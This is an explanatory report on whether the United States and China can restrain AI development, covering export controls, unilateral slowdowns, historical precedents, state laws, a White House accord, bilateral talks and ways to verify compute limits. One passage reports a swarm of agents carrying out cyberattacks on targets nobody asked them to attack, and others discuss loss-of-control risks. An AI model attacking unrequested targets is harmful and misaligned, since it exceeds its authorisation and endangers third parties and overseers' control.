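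That extreme case is unlikely, because Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests it would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington sold. Huang's side can reply that Beijing learned from four years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. If so, the controls have already done their harm, and new sales would probably restore little of the dependence they are meant to preserve. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites Chinese analysts who expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to Chinese chips. It also reports a CNBC forecast that tighter controls on chips and distillation could widen the gap between the two countries' best models through 2027.

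So far, export controls have slowed China's access to computing power and made it more expensive. They have also forced Chinese engineers to spend time working around weak chips and slow memory. But the US lead in models is still much smaller than its lead in chips, and China has not given up the contest. The controls' effect on models may grow as stockpiles run out and rented chips become harder to get, but the November 2026 rule is too recent to tell.

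## Can one country restrain its own AI development while the other continues?

The United States uses export controls to try to slow China's AI development. It could also slow its own development, and doing so without a matching Chinese commitment would be unilateral restraint. The usual objection is that China would continue and overtake the United States.

The objection that China would continue is strong against a long American pause and weaker against a short one, because the United States has some lead to give up. Earlier cases of restraint had different outcomes. After the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. After the United States gave up supersonic airliners, its rivals carried on and lost money. China enforced a limit on gene-edited babies much like the American one.

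The AI laws and promises the United States had adopted by December 2026 mostly add disclosure and audits. The only proposal that would stop companies from building more powerful systems is a bill with little chance of passing.

### The argument in four steps

1. If the United States slows its AI development, China will not.
2. China will then take the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of developing AI in haste.
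4. So the United States must not slow down.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic head Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same systems almost as fast. Even if every company in the democracies did so, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

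By September, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he still thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so he wants American companies to slow down only as much as their lead allows.

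His new position exposes a gap in the argument. China overtakes the United States only if the slowdown uses up the whole American lead, so the argument rules out long slowdowns but not short ones.

### Would China carry on?

Nobody knows how China would respond to an American slowdown, because the United States has never tried one. Chinese leaders have tightened and loosened their AI rules as their confidence changed, but Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep developing AI regardless of what Washington does. Even those in the industry who want a slowdown rarely ask the United States to act alone. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

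China's speed also depends partly on how much its developers copy. Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese companies extract abilities from American models, according to Quartz (2026). If he is right, an American slowdown would leave those companies with less to copy.

Suppose American developers lead by seven months and both sides are moving at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed and Chinese developers keep theirs, the Chinese developers catch up after 14 months. If having less to copy slows the Chinese developers by a quarter, catching up takes 28 months. Estimates of how much distillation matters vary widely, so the true effect could be much smaller.

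Rivals can copy safety research too. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, describes a simple model of this. One developer races and spends nothing on safety. The other can also race, with an even chance of finishing first, or put everything into safety and be certain to lose. Half of the second developer's safety work also protects the racer's system. An unsafe system has a 7 per cent chance of destroying the world and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future.

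Using a model in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) finds that the careful developer still does best by putting everything into safety, because it gains more from making the winner's system half safe than from an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. She warns that the model has many flaws and that the answer changes with its settings. The result also requires American developers to publish their safety work and Chinese developers to use it.

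### How much lead could the United States spend?

The American lead in model quality is short. Epoch AI's average estimate was seven months. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that Kimi K3, the Chinese model released in July, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to The Decoder, a UK AI Security Institute study found that models anyone can download were a few months behind the leading ones in cybersecurity.

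Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of ability. If American companies must not slow down by more than their lead over China, they can gain only about seven months. To gain more, they would need a longer lead or Chinese cooperation, and Amodei's plan seeks both.

The lead looks much larger when measured in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. He argues that as AI improves, computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. It can also put more AI to work in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. The United States could then accept losing a few months, because it could move faster afterwards.

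Parrack considers three ways this could fail: China might pool its computing power while American companies could not, export controls might break down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. If four American companies split the nine-to-one US advantage in computing power equally, each would have only a little over twice as much as a pooled Chinese national project. Amodei notes that some kinds of cooperation between American companies would be legally difficult without government support.

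Restraint could also reduce American influence abroad. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, points out that Alibaba's open model, Qwen, had three billion downloads in six months. He argues that Amodei's proposed tests and inspections would make it nearly impossible for American companies to offer open models, since nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. This is a real disadvantage, but it concerns whose products the world uses, and China could lead in that without building the most powerful AI.

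### Would a Chinese lead be worse than haste?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He expects Chinese projects to risk losing control of their AI in ways that he says American companies are working to prevent. He thinks that even without an accident, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. But his claim that American companies are more careful is open to doubt, because the agents that alarmed him belonged to an American company.

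Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. To produce and use drones, a country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could itself be dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed they were about to fall permanently behind, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development while they still could.

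Others think the main danger is the technology, whoever builds it. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI. Similarly, the Toda Peace Institute argues that a catastrophic loss of control would harm countries both inside and outside Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies.

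Grace's 2022 essay shows how the level of danger changes the choice of whether to build a weapon. Each of two players owns ten units of wealth and can pay one unit to build. If only one builds, it takes everything the other has. Grace then adds some chance that, if one or both players build, a disaster follows in which both lose their ten units. The table gives the payoff for one player.

| Who builds | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
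|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only this player | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If building carries no risk of disaster, each player does better to build, whatever its rival does. If the risk is 50 per cent, each does best by copying the other. If disaster is certain, neither should build.

The same payoffs give two thresholds for p, the risk of disaster. A player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20p, which falls below zero once p exceeds 45 per cent. If the rival builds, a player can expect −1 − 10p from building too and −10 from holding back, so building is better until p reaches 90 per cent.

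Grace invented the payoffs to illustrate the point, and they greatly understate how bad extinction would be. If a disaster meant losing 100 units instead of ten, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8 per cent. Grace reports that the typical AI researcher surveyed put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent.

However, the 90 per cent figure would not change. In this game a second builder adds nothing to the risk, so a player gains no safety by holding back once the rival has decided to build. If two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, as seems likely for AI, holding back becomes worthwhile at a lower level of risk. The argument for racing therefore depends heavily on being sure that the rival will race anyway.

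### Biological weapons: the rival cheated

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited American research to defences such as vaccines, and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. He asked for no Soviet promise in return. His advisers thought biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. They also saw no advantage in showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

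In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Soon afterwards it secretly expanded its own programme through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

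The Soviet germ weapons program is the strongest case for the claim that a rival will not stop when the other country does. The program gave the Soviet Union a clear lead in these weapons but no visible advantage over the United States, whose nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. The known deaths from the program were among Soviet citizens. AI has many more military and civilian uses than germ weapons, and a country that fell behind in it might have no substitute.

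Suspicion also helped keep the Soviet programme going. Former participants have said that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were continuing in secret. Nixon's decision was genuine, but without inspections he had no way to prove it.

### Supersonic airliners: the rivals carried on and lost money

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner, partly because Britain and France were already working on Concorde. Congress ended the funding in March 1971 because of the cost, the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere, although supporters warned that the country would lose its leadership in aviation.

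The other two supersonic airliner programmes continued. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew in December 1968, two months before Concorde, but it carried passengers for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978. Concorde flew until 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought it, and the two governments never recovered its development costs. Boeing went on to dominate the airliner market with slower aircraft such as the 747.

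The United States came last in the race to build a supersonic airliner but lost little, because supersonic airliners were a bad business. Its aviation regulator also closed much of Concorde's potential market in 1973 by banning civil supersonic flights over American land. Advanced AI already has many paying customers, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much a country would lose by falling behind. It does show that people who warn about lost leadership can correctly predict who will be first and still overestimate how much that matters.

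### Gene-edited babies: the rival had a limit of its own

Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit. Since late 2015 Congress has stopped the American drug regulator, the FDA, from considering clinical trials that would create babies with these edits. In theory this left China free to develop the technology without American competition.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese officials halted his work rather than celebrating it as a world first, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

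China's health ministry had prohibited the practice in guidelines issued in 2003, so China was not copying the United States. Both countries had their own reasons to hold back, including the danger to the children and public disgust. Neither could expect a quick military or commercial gain, so this restraint was much easier than giving up a powerful AI system would be.

### Grace's list of resisted technologies

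Grace's essay gives about ten examples of technologies that people developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include germline editing, nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. She notes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.

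Sometimes a useful technology goes undeveloped for years even though nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

Her examples are good evidence against the idea that any valuable technology is inevitable, but weaker evidence about a contest between great powers, because few of them involve one rival holding back while the other continued. Where that did happen, the country that continued sometimes gained. The United States almost stopped building nuclear power stations after the 1970s, and China has since built dozens of reactors.

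Grace also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard, who persuaded colleagues around 1940 to stop publishing research on nuclear fission so that it would not help Germany. The research itself continued. The absence of American fission papers from the journals inadvertently alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who guessed that the work had become secret and in 1942 urged Stalin to start a bomb project. As with Nixon's decision, a rival could not see what had stopped and assumed the worst, but this time the suspicion was correct.

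### State laws on AI

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

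None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to get a state's approval before releasing a model. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls SB 53 "relatively light touch" and notes that it passed almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. The laws could slow a company indirectly if it delayed a release because of an embarrassing audit, or if legislators passed stricter rules in response to incident reports.

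Opponents of state AI laws have cited competition with China as a reason to block them. In November 2025 President Trump wrote that China would easily catch up unless one federal standard replaced the states' separate rules, and the following month he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, campaigned against a sponsor of the RAISE Act, arguing that such laws would help China win the AI race.

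Competition with China is a weak argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It depends on the laws slowing American developers enough to matter, but a company with $500 million a year in revenue can publish a safety plan without losing months of research. According to Amodei, both laws exempt smaller companies. Opponents have a better argument that fifty different sets of state rules would be costly to follow.

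### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary promises, and on 29 September 2026 the president signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and says the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

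The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each must now set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews will follow in January. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord still has no penalties.

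The accord therefore adds audits without slowing development. An auditor could find that a model is dangerous, but the published commitments don't require the company to stop working on it.

A week before the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson used competition with China to argue for keeping the rules voluntary. He said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. His remarks appear in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency that cites Reuters. Bessent took a middle position, saying that AI companies should answer for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead.

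### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would slow AI development directly. Its sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes two main steps:

- A permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, which covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
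- A pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules and can review models.

Under the bill, individuals who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty". After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but it has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. The magazine Reason argued in November that the definition of superintelligence is broad enough to outlaw existing AI.

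Johnson's objection to a moratorium is much stronger against this bill than against a disclosure law. Congress would have to create a department, and its staff would have to write rules and learn to test models. That would probably take longer than American models' lead of about seven months.

The sponsors answer the objection with provisions that would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development elsewhere. But their summary does not make the American pause conditional on China agreeing to one. The dialogue on AI that the two governments have set up includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

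| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Direct limit on development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar rules, with annual audits from 2028 | No |
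| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams, outside auditors, board oversight | No |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Proposed | Pause, federal approval, ban on superintelligence | Yes |

### How the slowdown debate looked from China

Chinese commentators said that Americans on both sides of this debate wanted to hold China back. The article that Sputnik carried first appeared in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. In it, the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua described talk of a slowdown as a way to stop competitors from closing the gap, and predicted that "No company will actually slow down."

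Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said Americans assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, was more diplomatic, criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for open development of AI.

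Global Times picks experts who support the party's line, so these remarks are poor evidence of what Chinese scientists think about the risks. Some of those scientists have given warnings much like Amodei's. But the commentators had grounds for suspicion. Along with a slowdown, Amodei called for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". In January he had described chip controls as a way to slow autocracies for a few years and give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

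Ma's prediction about the companies also had some support when he made it. The only step Anthropic had taken on its own was to promise outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, says this was the first time an AI laboratory had committed to unilateral measures, but calls them modest. Evaluators don't slow a company down, but they could confirm a slowdown if one ever happened, and Nixon had no similar means of verification to offer the Soviet Union in 1969.

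Chip controls lengthen the American lead, which lets the United States slow its AI development with less risk of being overtaken. But they also give Chinese officials a reason to see an American slowdown as part of a plan to keep China behind, and so to continue their own development.

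## Can the two countries restrain each other by agreement or by threat?

An agreement could remove the main danger of slowing down alone, because each country would hold back only as long as the other did. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit anything either of them builds.

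The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, starting with things each could observe from outside the other's borders. AI chips and data centres can also be counted, but checking what they are used for is much harder. Some American writers therefore think threats are more likely to work. They argue that each country will hold back if it fears the other would sabotage a bid for dominance.

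### What the two governments have agreed

On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification and covers only one use of AI. It also required little concession from either leader, since neither had an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine.

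The two governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to new ones at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials at trade talks in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls stayed off the agenda. China's commerce ministry called the AI part of the talks a "first dialogue", according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

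The presidents endorsed both ideas in Washington later that week. The American wording below comes from Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
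| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". More importantly, neither government defined what would count as an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it was unclear what each would tell the other. By mid-November officials still had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

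Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison is fair, and it shows the channel's limits. A hotline can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but both countries can keep building weapons even when it works.

Within days of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He instead announced the voluntary accord with six American companies. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that even when he agreed to the alert system, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

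### Shenzhen and the missing session

The presidents met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They agreed to draw up an action plan for overall relations, but the Chinese account mentions no limit on AI. Trump told the summit that he opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The chip disputes remained unresolved, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the two men to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

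The new dialogue has no known results. In October a reporter asked when it would first meet, and Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that it had taken place.

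### Who wants more, and who doesn't

In Chow's report, some former US officials who support agreement argue that talks show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. This is a good argument for an American audience, but it may make Chinese officials less willing to speak freely. Amodei thinks strict rules for AI would require cooperation with China. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, has suggested that his state could build trust with China first while the federal government moves slowly.

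Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out an agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that is more specific than anything the two governments have published. The agenda includes a shared definition of "major risk", deadlines for reporting incidents, and consequences for failing to report them. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

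Some people in each country suspect the other of using AI safety to gain an advantage. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Chinese commentators had already called talk of a slowdown a way to hold China back. The governments also disagree about where rules should come from. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)), but the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

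Sceptics on both sides have better arguments than these accusations. Americans can point to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. They can also argue that a free press and independent courts would make an American violation easier to expose than a Chinese one. Chinese officials can reply that a freeze would lock in America's lead in computing power, and that Washington tightened its rules on renting chips in the same month it wanted to discuss shared risks.

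### What a real limit would need

A binding limit on AI needs something to count, a way to check the count and a cost for cheating. Computing power is the usual candidate for counting, because it depends on physical equipment. The amount a training run uses is roughly

operations = chips × operations per second × share of speed achieved × seconds

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and developers might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Reaching the threshold would then take 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The chips would draw about 40 megawatts, including their share of the power used by the rest of the data centre.

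A developer could also do the same work with about 8,000 chips in a year, so a rule has to cover total computing and not just the size of a site. Better methods are a harder problem because they reduce the computing a model needs. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's final training run for V3, the model underneath R1, used about 4 per cent of the threshold, so a limit at 10²⁶ operations would have missed the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, and a lower limit covers more developers and is harder to check.

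The cost of cheating depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if its rival catches it, which happens with probability p. Cheating is a bad bet when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

The loss has to exceed only a quarter of the gain if the chance of detection is 80 per cent, but four times the gain if the chance is 20 per cent.

When one great power cheats on an agreement, the usual penalty is that the other side abandons it too. That penalty is serious if the other side can then catch up, but if AI soon speeds up AI research, a rival that discovers the cheating a year late may never do so. An AI agreement would therefore need faster detection than most arms treaties do.

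### The 1963 test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain informally stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviets ended the pause in September 1961, and within two months they had exploded the largest bomb ever tested.

Negotiators wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans asked for at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites. Soviet leaders, who saw inspectors as spies, offered no more than three.

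In July 1963 the three governments dropped underground tests from the treaty and agreed in less than two weeks. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them without entering Soviet territory. The United States had detected the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 from radioactive dust that one of its aircraft collected over the Pacific.

Fear also helped produce the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war nine months earlier, and parents worried about radioactive fallout in milk. But the treaty was acceptable to both militaries mainly because it let them keep testing underground. The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after 1963. The ban therefore protected people's health far more than it slowed the arms race. France and China refused to join.

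### The 1972 missile agreements

By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, and each superpower could destroy the other even after a first strike. Reconnaissance satellites could count missile silos, which had been impossible at the start of the missile gap. They flew over Soviet territory under the principle that Sputnik had helped establish.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited each country to two missile defence sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Without limits on defences, each side would have built more missiles to overwhelm the other's, an example of the security dilemma. Both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites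 or hide weapons from them.

The freeze limited launchers but not warheads, which satellites could not detect. The United States and the Soviet Union then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing within the rules. AI developers could respond to a limit on chips in a similar way, by getting more out of each chip.

Satellites also revealed a violation in 1983, when they found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty forbade it. Soviet officials denied the violation until the foreign minister admitted it in 1989. Because the radar took years to build and could not have been finished in secret, American officials had time to object.

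### Which conditions hold for AI?

| Condition | Nuclear tests, 1963 | Missiles, 1972 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Explosions | Launchers and defence sites | Chips and data centres, though they are a poor measure of ability |
| Visible from outside | Yes, except underground | Yes, except warheads | Large buildings, but not the work inside |
| Few civilian uses | Yes | Yes | No |
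| Similar strength | The US was ahead, but both had just finished large test series | Roughly | Close in models, far apart in computing power |
| Shared alarm | War scare and fallout | Cost and danger of a race in defences | Growing, but leaders dispute it |

The biggest difference between limiting AI and limiting missiles is that data centres also have civilian uses. Inspectors who find an undeclared missile silo have found a violation, because a silo has only one purpose. But a data centre can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a banned model at night, and inspectors would need access to commercial secrets to tell which it was doing.

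Unequal computing power could also block a deal, because the United States would be reluctant to give up its advantage and China to accept it permanently. But an agreement can set different limits for each side. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers allowed the Soviets more launchers than the Americans, who accepted this partly because they led in bombers and multiple warheads.

The Cold War record on intrusive inspection is more encouraging. Under a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at one in Utah. In 1963, Soviet leaders rejected even seven brief visits a year. The change took a very different Soviet leader and 24 years, a long time by the standards of AI development.

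Nuclear arms control is itself in poor condition. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen in November, in their first three-way talks. The Associated Press wrote in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) that the meeting might change history "or become a quickly forgotten photo op".

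### Checking chips and data centres

Verification could begin at the factory, since TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. A register could record each chip and its owner. Satellites can spot large data centres from their cooling equipment and power lines, and inspectors could then check that the registered chips are there.

Chips could also help to prove where they are. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) discusses a method in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times its signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply does not establish whether the chip is near or far, and the method cannot show what the chip is doing.

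Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes a way to check the work itself in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
3. The developer gives them a record of its training runs.
4. Inspectors repeat small parts of that training and check that the results match the fingerprints.

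Random sampling makes this surprisingly powerful. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a banned training run. The chance that a sample of 100 chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. Smugglers may have taken several times as many restricted Nvidia chips into China as that run would need. China also makes its own chips, which an American or Taiwanese register would not cover. To cover those, Beijing would have to open Huawei's and SMIC's factories to inspectors while the United States was trying to hold both companies back.

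Another gap is that companies have already installed millions of chips without Shavit's fingerprint feature. Governments may also distrust new chips. In 2025 American legislators proposed making exported chips report their location, and Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors" in the H20. The inspecting country has to trust that the owner has not tampered with a monitoring device, and the owner has to trust that the device is not a tool for spying or sabotage.

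*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining six largely independent methods, so that a country would have to defeat all of them to cheat. The methods include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the technology still needs development. The two governments could fund that work jointly before agreeing on any limit, as seismologists improved the detection of underground nuclear tests long before governments were ready to ban them.

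### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers could restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A country that raced far ahead in AI might come to dominate its rivals, or lose control of its system and endanger everyone.
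2. Its rivals would find both outcomes intolerable.
3. They could stop the project by tampering with it secretly, launching cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, or, in the last resort, bombing it.
4. Because each country expects this, none makes an open bid for dominance.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, argues that the great powers already deter each other from seeking dominance in AI, because rivals would sabotage the AI projects of any state that tried. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make the arrangement more stable, the paper recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspections.

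Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name implies. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first at an AI system a rival is still building, based on intelligence about what that system might become.

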